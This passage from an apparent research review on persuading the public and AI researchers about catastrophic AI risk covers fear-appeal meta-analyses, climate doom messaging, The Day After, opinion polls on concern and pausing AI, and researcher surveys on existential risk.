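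*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined how two kinds of hope in frightening messages affected people's intentions and behaviour. Messages that presented the recommended action as effective had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Assuring people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without). For AI, this would mean persuading people that a law could slow development, rather than that writing to a legislator is easy. In 17 comparisons, the message cast doubt on the action it recommended, for example by warning that people can catch HIV even with a condom, but still had an effect of 0.23. Hopeless messages therefore seem to be less effective than hopeful ones, but don't seem to make people do the opposite of what they recommend.

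Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were less optimistic in *Threatening communication*. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and hope independently and measured what people did, which left six. In those, threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could deal with it. This is a small set, but it suits the question better than the larger collections, which mostly compare hopeful messages in some studies with hopeless ones in others. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour, in which a frightening flipchart did not increase tetanus vaccinations.

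This evidence somewhat supports Ladish's preference for "playing to your outs" over "dying with dignity". A bleak message can alarm people, but it is much less certain to make them act.

### Sharing the doom and planting fewer trees

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on a gloomy message about a global danger. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or messages, or to a passage from a literary text. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and decided whether to share a fact about food emissions on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid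 for a real tree for each page.

| Outcome | Effect of the doom-and-gloom message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Small at most (the best of the 11 added 2.3 points out of 100) |
| Support for climate policy | No average loss (the best added 2.6 points), but a drop among people with low to moderate initial belief |
| Willingness to share | Up 12.1%, the largest increase of the 11 |
| Trees planted | Fewer than after the literary text |

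A campaigner who judged messages by how often people shared them would have chosen the gloomy one. Gloom helps a warning reach people, but may lead them to do less about it.

Participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience, rather than because gloom made them feel helpless, since the messages that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest to get through. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five messages increased planting, but the gloomy one did not. Half of all participants completed every page, which left little room for any message to raise the total.

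The loss of policy support among doubters is more worrying for people who warn about AI. Average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, and the gloomy message reduced policy support only among people below about 65. Most people are much less sure that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the AI Impacts poll, the median P(doom) was 11%. The typical audience for an AI warning therefore probably resembles the climate doubters more than the believers, although a probability of extinction isn't the same as a rating of belief.

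Campaigners also have reason to doubt their own intuitions about which messages will work. In a linked study, academics predicted the results for American participants, and their predictions for tree planting were no more accurate than assuming that no message would have any effect. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found several messages that did motivate people, but the popular method of telling people their carbon footprint did not.

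### Liking what seems certain

In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost showed 288 people one of five expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Republicans who read that Gore would probably win rated a Gore presidency as more desirable, and a Bush presidency as less desirable, than Republicans who read that Bush would probably win. Democrats showed a similar pattern, although their shift toward Bush was weaker and could have been due to chance. People who supported neither party didn't adjust their ratings. In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students minded a large rise in tuition fees less when they read that it was more likely, but the likelihood of a small rise made no difference. People seem to view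 outcomes that matter to them more favorably when they expect them to happen.

People may accept a restriction they see as certain but resist one they might still escape. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, had 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read about no plan, those told the change was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it was probable liked them less. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects. In a second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving. Phoning at the wheel became less important to them if the ban was certain, and more important if the ban had a small chance of failing. Neither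 effect appeared when the ban was in India.

The experiments were small, with about 25 to 32 people in each group, and several of the differences were close to the threshold for statistical significance. The results are also somewhat at odds with the earlier work, since students facing an 80% chance of higher fees had become less opposed to them, whereas drivers facing a very likely ban resisted it. A pending vote may suggest to people that they can still change the outcome, which a percentage alone does not.

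If the pattern holds for AI, telling people that nobody can stop it would make those with a stake in it like it more, even if they learned nothing new about what it will do. They may just stop minding, which differs from fatalism because they need not conclude that effort is useless. Barnett and colleagues give reasons for moving from "inevitable" to "we should be glad", but the experiments suggest that many readers would go along without any. A doomer who announces that it is too late could have the same effect. The two-camp framing might counter this effect, since a story about a fight implies that either side could still win, but no one has tested this.

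Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise something abhorrent, such as a law under which the state arranges all marriages. Hardly anyone will come to approve of extinction, but people who think superintelligence is certain to arrive could cope by deciding that it isn't very dangerous, which would harm the case for delay just as much.

The same psychology could help a law that slows AI once the law is in force. Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies in which people rationalised changes more once the changes took effect. San Franciscans did this with a ban on plastic water bottles, for example. Developers and chatbot users might therefore resist a pacing law most while legislators are debating it, and mind it less once it takes effect.

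### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die protect themselves by pushing the thought away and defending their self-esteem and view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from this that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which is partly why they prefer warnings about everyday harms.

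Terror management theory predicts that fear appeals that mention death will work better after a delay, when the first defences have worn off, and worse when they ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as a tan. Tannenbaum and colleagues collected 248 samples from research on fear appeals, including 89 in which the message contained the word "death", and found neither prediction supported.

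Their figures slightly support the theory. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, it was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated such pairs as equal if their confidence intervals overlapped. These intervals barely overlap, but comparing the two figures directly gives a p-value of about 0.02. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first, but it didn't make people reject the message, and in the 14 samples measured more than two weeks later the effect was 0.35.

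In a classic experiment on terror management theory, Americans who had thought about their own death sided more strongly with a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. More than a dozen laboratories tried to reproduce this result in a project called Many Labs 4 and failed. Defenders of the theory dispute the analysis, and one failed replication doesn't refute decades of work, but the theory is a weak basis for telling campaigners never to mention extinction.

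### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. The film is probably the best-studied case of a frightening message about mass death reaching a whole country. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) is a history of how people received it.

In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) expected the film to reduce people's intention to prevent nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. The 63 students in the study who watched it generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards.

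Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again after it. As critics of doom would expect, people felt less able to make a difference, rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, and had less desire to survive one. But nuclear war also became more salient to them, and they were more likely to say they intended to act against it, especially if they had watched the film. Apparently, a message can leave people feeling weaker but more willing to act, at least by their own account.

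Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the widely publicised controversy around it, and Arms Control Today's *The Day After* recalls that the network followed the film with a live discussion between officials and the astronomer Carl Sagan. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, a public quarrel can draw attention to an issue even among people who miss the original warning, which is a point in favour of any framing that gets a quarrel onto the news. But other events could also have affected both groups, such as the Soviet walkout from missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

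President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy on the Cold War. The film's effect can't be separated from that of the other events.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the film succeeded, and say this was because people in 1983 still remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. Their explanation is reasonable, but it undermines their argument from terror management, because a film about nuclear war reminds people of death as forcefully as a book about AI does. If viewers responded because the danger was familiar, the obstacle to warning people about AI is that its danger is unfamiliar.

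### From cancer to AI

Unfamiliarity may be a large obstacle. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.06 for the environment and society, the category closest to AI. The 0.06 figure comes from 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics in their larger collection. Still, the overall average of about 0.3 probably overstates the effect for AI.

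Expert disagreement also makes an AI warning harder to deliver. Doctors agree that smoking is harmful, but someone who warns about AI has to admit that experts disagree about the danger, and that even those who agree about it disagree about whether a pause would help. Disagreement about a pause could weaken the warning more, because fear appeals were more effective when people were confident that the remedy would work.

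In most of these experiments, people could protect themselves by acting alone. A vaccinated person is safer even if nobody else gets the vaccine, whereas someone who writes to a legislator about AI is no safer unless enough others do the same and the law passes. An honest campaigner can't promise that one letter will work, but can point to campaigns that did. The climate experiment included a similar message about the effectiveness of collective action, which increased support for climate policy among people who already believed at least modestly in climate change.

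## What opinion polls show about concern and priority

People who believe AI threatens humanity may still care more about other issues. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

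### Belief without priority

Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. Out of every 1,000 voters, 270 expected extinction, 60 ranked AI that high, and about 20 did both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 16 would do both by chance (27% of 60). So voters who expect extinction seem hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue, and most of the 60 must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or electricity bills. Because of rounding, the 20 could be anything from about 10 to 30, so there may be a modest link. But if campaigners convinced another 100 of these voters to expect extinction, and they set priorities as the existing believers do, the 60 would grow by only about 2.

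It is a little unfair to say these voters "don't care", because someone limited to two issues can be frightened of AI and still put rent and healthcare first. Many probably also didn't mean "likely" literally, since few people who seriously expected AI to kill their children would rank it below inflation.

Earlier polls give more reason for doubt. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. When YouGov had recently asked without a time limit, 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. Answers that range from 9% to 44% within a few weeks can't all be carefully thought-out forecasts. Rethink Priorities worried about "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when a pollster asks.

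Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion, where ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI a priority. That would be a problem for people who want to buy time, because they need public pressure before the crisis. But a small crisis might be enough, and the Hugging Face incident did impress the people in Engagious' dial tests.

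Congressional staff seem to know that AI ranks low among voters' priorities. In April, senior staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November midterms. Inflation was named by 93% and AI or data centres by 6%, with little difference between the parties. Legislators with such advice have little electoral reason to take on the AI companies.

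### Whether AI became a higher priority

Concern about AI has almost certainly grown since 2023. In YouGov's poll that year, 18% of Americans were very concerned that AI might end the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. The questions were worded differently, but probably not differently enough to explain why the share who were very concerned doubled. The share of Americans who are angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

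People can be "very concerned" about an outcome because it would be terrible, even if they seldom think about it. Rethink Priorities therefore asked in 2023 how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said little or not at all. Fox News asked voters a somewhat similar question in December 2025, and 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

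General opinion moved less during 2026. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64%, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites a figure above 70% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, so differences between pollsters are larger than any trend.

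It is unclear whether AI rose in voters' priorities that autumn. In October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) put the cost of living further ahead than ever, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the economy, healthcare and the Iran war in the lead. AI could have risen a long way and still ranked below these issues. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that data centres had become prominent in major races, but only repeating The Argument's question would show whether its 6% had grown.

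High importance ratings are a poor guide to which issues people would put first, because respondents can rate every issue highly. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, but about as many said the same about protecting workers.

Polls also can't show what caused the rise in concern since 2023. Over those three years people heard from campaigners, but many also started using AI, worried about their jobs, and saw the heads of AI companies call for a slowdown. A pollster who interviews a fresh sample each time can measure the total change but not how much each cause contributed.

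### Slow down, pause or stop

Most Americans have wanted slower AI development for as long as pollsters have asked, though support for particular measures varies with the question. Some of the figures come from groups with a position on the issue. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen collected several in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer survey by the firm, of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026.

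| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research, after a line on each side's view | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| YouGov, 2023 | Much the same, in three wordings | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Preference on the speed of AI development | 72% prefer slowing down |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds support |
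| Ipsos, March 2026 | Agree or disagree that AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options comes closest to your view of what AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Nearly two-thirds of respondents supported a pause when Bryson Gillette asked about that policy alone, but only 30% chose stopping when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down. The polls were a year apart, but people hadn't become less worried in between, so many people would probably accept a pause but prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. A slowdown is therefore easier to sell to the public than a pause,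 and it can gain as much time if it lasts.

The question wording in the 2023 polls offers some evidence about how the two-camp framing affects support for a pause. One YouGov version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had and that others disagreed, and suggested that this more neutral wording might explain why it found less support. But 60% still supported the pause in a YouGov version that included a short opposing statement. Telling people that technology leaders are divided therefore seems to reduce support for a pause only slightly, at least when neither side is given a label. That is more encouraging than the AI Impacts poll, in which most people who changed their P(doom) after reading counterarguments lowered it.

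Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the survey, 58% opposed building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Someone could oppose what companies are doing without wanting a law against it, for example because they would prefer the government to build it.

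Most of these questions also leave out the downsides of delay. Quinnipiac's question mentioned one, and 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But it didn't mention China or postponed cures. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 60% said the same of competing with other countries. Support for a pause might fall if its opponents spent money reminding people of these two reasons.

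People can also support a policy without acting on it. Public Citizen cites a poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". That wording includes an argument for regulation. Even without that problem, most of the 76% would probably choose their candidate on other issues, since few people rank AI among their top two issues. None of these pollsters checked afterwards whether respondents wrote to anyone or changed their vote.

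### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. When Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general, 27% of respondents trusted them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024.

This distrust probably helps people who want delay. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey to show that Americans who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support slowing AI down or banning advanced systems, while those who trusted the government were more inclined to support both. Campaigners for delay would therefore do best if people distrusted the companies and trusted the government, but many distrust both. Distrust also makes company leaders less persuasive when they give warnings, which fits the conservatives'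 indifference to them in the dial tests.

### Party lines

The two-camp framing would do the most harm if "doomer" came to mean Democrat and "accelerationist" came to mean Republican. People would then adopt their party's position on AI, and a new government could repeal any AI law the previous one had passed.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found no party difference in support for an AI pause, although Democrats were keener on a federal regulator. In late 2024, Democrats trusted AI more than Republicans did. The Rutgers survey found that 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53%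 of Democrats called the risks very serious, as did 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

A partisan gap has probably opened, but these questions differ too much to measure how fast. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI may be part of the reason, since voters often follow their own party's president and resist the other party's.

So far, though, the parties haven't divided along the same lines as the two camps. Most Republicans also think AI is going too fast, and only 8% of all adults think it is going too slowly, so accelerationists have hardly any public following. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats want the government to prioritise human control. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% agreed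 with neither party's AI policies.

The parties disagree more about working with other countries. In May, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democratic voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation internationally, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This split matters most to people who want a delay so long that it would require an agreement with China.

Outside the United States, the Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues used the results to argue for warning about everyday harms. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and reported the results in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People chose about 56% of the proposals that put safety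 first and 44% of those that put innovation first, and these preferences did not depend on whether they were on the left or the right. The Chinese preference for safety, however, was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents also preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference between the two. There is therefore no strong public demand for an international agreement in China or the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

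### Whether people think AI can be stopped

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 67% of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, 23% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it, and the rest weren't sure. The survey had just told respondents that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, which may have raised the 67% figure.

Many of those who expected superhuman AI still wanted to resist it. Since 67% of adults expected it and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, at least three in ten did both. People who knew most about what AI can already do were the most likely to expect superhuman AI (77%, against 54% of those who knew least), and they were also more supportive of strong regulation. Laurin and colleagues' experiments would suggest the reverse, since people in them came to view whatever seemed certain more favorably.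 But people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, and someone might expect superhuman AI without thinking it unstoppable, simply because nobody is trying very hard to prevent it.

Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* covers whether it is too late to stop AI. According to its headline, readers think it is, yet 46% of the more than 1,700 who responded wanted AI development stopped now. These readers chose to take part, so the results can't be generalized to the public, but they are another sign that people who doubt AI can be stopped may still want to try.

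Fatalism was also rare among the reasons people gave in 2023 for rejecting a warning. That year the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of those who disagreed:

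| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

One person wrote that "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes", but too few people mentioned inevitability for it to get its own category. Few complained about gloom either, though the statement they were responding to was a single calm sentence, which gave them little to complain about. The most common reason for disagreeing was about priority, and some of those who gave it may have objected only to the comparison with nuclear war. People also don't always know why they disagree, and may have thought of a reason only when asked.

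The "not yet" answers are a particular problem for anyone trying to buy time. Many people thought they didn't need to worry about extinction in 2023 because AI couldn't cause it yet. One respondent was reassured by Siri's failure to take dictation reliably, though it would be harder to feel reassured by that after the Hugging Face incident. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations have to start early.

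## How AI researchers respond to arguments about catastrophic risk

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 machine-learning researchers, engineers and graduate students, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Their views matter more than most voters' to anyone who wants to buy time for safety research, because a frontier developer can't train a new model if enough of its researchers refuse to work on it.

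### Objections from 2022

Field took the survey's statements from interviews in which Vael Gates put the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI researchers in 2022. Field had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, pick out the main objections in 42 of the transcripts, and turned the nine most common into statements that people could agree or disagree with. The recurring objections were that AGI is too distant to worry about, that AI is a tool with no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that the danger is exaggerated.

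According to Field, Gates also found that these researchers preferred material that was written by other machine-learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has said that engineers start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse, whereas philosophers start from the most advanced system they can imagine and reason backwards with thought experiments. A lot of the early writing on AI risk, including most of Yudkowsky's, was philosophical in this sense, so it was badly suited to the people who could have acted on it.

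Researchers also considered what the people making the arguments stood to gain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms, responded to the open letters of 2023. Some accused well-known signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others pointed out that several signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development without a letter. Nearly all the critics complained that the letters neglected current problems. These critics were not accelerationists, but they were unwilling to join a campaign led by chief executives.

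### Concerned, but not convinced

Field's respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
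| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

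Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 2% can think both that it deserves attention and that Yudkowsky exaggerates. People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, so they are likely to be more receptive to a campaigner who asks for more safety research than to one who asks them to accept a high P(doom).

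The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, perhaps because they were already interested in the subject. The published percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The difference between safety researchers and everyone else is large enough to take seriously, but the small differences between academics and people in industry could easily be due to chance.

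### Tools and agents

People who thought AI would be a tool without goals also tended to think they could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think researchers should be concerned. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People with the first view tended to want AGI sooner, and people with the second tended to want it later.

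Field's groups of beliefs resemble the views of accelerationists and doomers, but they are weaker evidence that researchers form two camps than they seem. Field linked beliefs when the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Correlations like these would also appear if most researchers were spread out along a range, with few at either end. Field grouped beliefs rather than people, and didn't test whether any researchers were in the middle.

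The views of AI as a tool and AI as an agent don't match the public camps very well either. E/acc's founders expect and welcome intelligence outgrowing the human body, which is much closer to the agent view. Someone who sees AI as a tool can still want tight control over the companies that use it. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Of the respondents, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about, and this opinion had little to do with which worldview they held.

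### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AI systems with very different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any final goal. The idea is central to arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The 21% given in the abstract as the share who had heard of it is actually the share who knew it well or fairly well.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name.

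Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, since people who knew the safety literature were more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field could easily have the causation backwards, since people who are already worried about AI read about it, and people who think the worry is nonsense don't. This matters to campaigners, who could win researchers over by teaching them if Field is right. Safety researchers also account for some of the pattern. Only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, and up to 8 of those may have been safety researchers, who know the term because of their job. Even with them included, the correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks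 overstated was only −0.23. Many respondents also accepted the idea without knowing the term well, as at least 14% barely knew it but expected drives for self-preservation to emerge.

### Four readings

An experiment can separate teaching from self-selection, and Field ran a small one. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated them again:

- In "Myths and Moonshine", Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarises the worry about alignment.
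- In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the computer scientist Bill Joy warns about dangerous technologies, mostly other than AI.
- In "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a vivid account of rapid progress in the near future.
- A WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction, served as the baseline.

After reading the texts, people were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more likely to say researchers should be concerned. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the WIRED article produced similar reactions to Aschenbrenner's essay. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but it didn't clearly change more minds than the others. In the earlier AI Impacts poll, people had also rated the music argument highly without being persuaded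 by it.

Field takes the result as a sign that these worldviews resist change. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With so few people, comparing the groups' answers afterwards would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. Comparing how much each person's answers changed is more sensitive, but would probably still miss an effect as small as the quarter-point shift that extinction headlines caused among the public in Hoes and Gilardi's studies. Reading for under five minutes is also a weak test of whether people who have spent years in AI research will change their views.

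The written comments are more useful to someone drafting a warning. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two objected to extrapolating a trend, and one of them noted that Moore's law would eventually require transistors smaller than physics allows. Researchers seem to want a technical argument from someone who knows how the systems work, as Gates's interviewees did. Russell's success is consistent with the failure of expert opinion in the AI Impacts poll, because Russell gives reasons, whereas the poll's text reported other people's probabilities.

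### Five per cent probability, 3% top worry

Two much larger surveys seem to disagree about how worried researchers are. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers who responded gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report a survey from June and July 2024 with 4,260 usable responses. Only about 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often.

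Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions took what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others who shared his view also declined, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that respondents answered four differently worded questions about catastrophic risk, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of words, although every version asks about something like extinction.

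The London survey is biased in the opposite direction, because its coders sorted the answers into 51 categories, which spread worries about advanced AI across several of them. Existential risk got 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified safety 1.6% and disempowerment 1.0%. Together they come to as much as 12%, depending on how many answers the coders put in more than one category. That is about as much as the largest single category, malicious use (10.6%). Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete, and adds that it was about the same in universities and industry. The 4,260 respondents were only 4.3% of the people invited, a lower response rate than in Field's survey.

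Even without these problems, the two results would be compatible. A researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. American voters show the same gap between believing in a risk and having it at the front of their minds. Campaigners who quote the 5% to show that researchers are alarmed, and critics who quote the 3% to show that they aren't, both mistake one measure for the other.

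### How fast researchers want to go

Researchers were divided over pace in both surveys. In 2023, The Decoder reports, 15.6% wanted AI to develop much faster, three times as many as wanted it much slower, and 27% were content with the current pace. The remaining half or so wanted it somewhat faster or slower. But 70% wanted research on reducing AI's risks to have a higher priority. Tech Brew (2025) reports figures, apparently from the London survey, in which four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. Half thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI.

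The public was more cautious than researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of British adults in a 2023 survey. Researchers were also more opposed to prohibitions, although the evidence comes from questions about AI that can feel and perceive, a different issue from catastrophe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reported that in May 2024, 66% of 582 AI researchers opposed a government ban on building such systems, compared with 41% of American adults. Among the public, 66% supported immediate regulation, compared with 41% of researchers.

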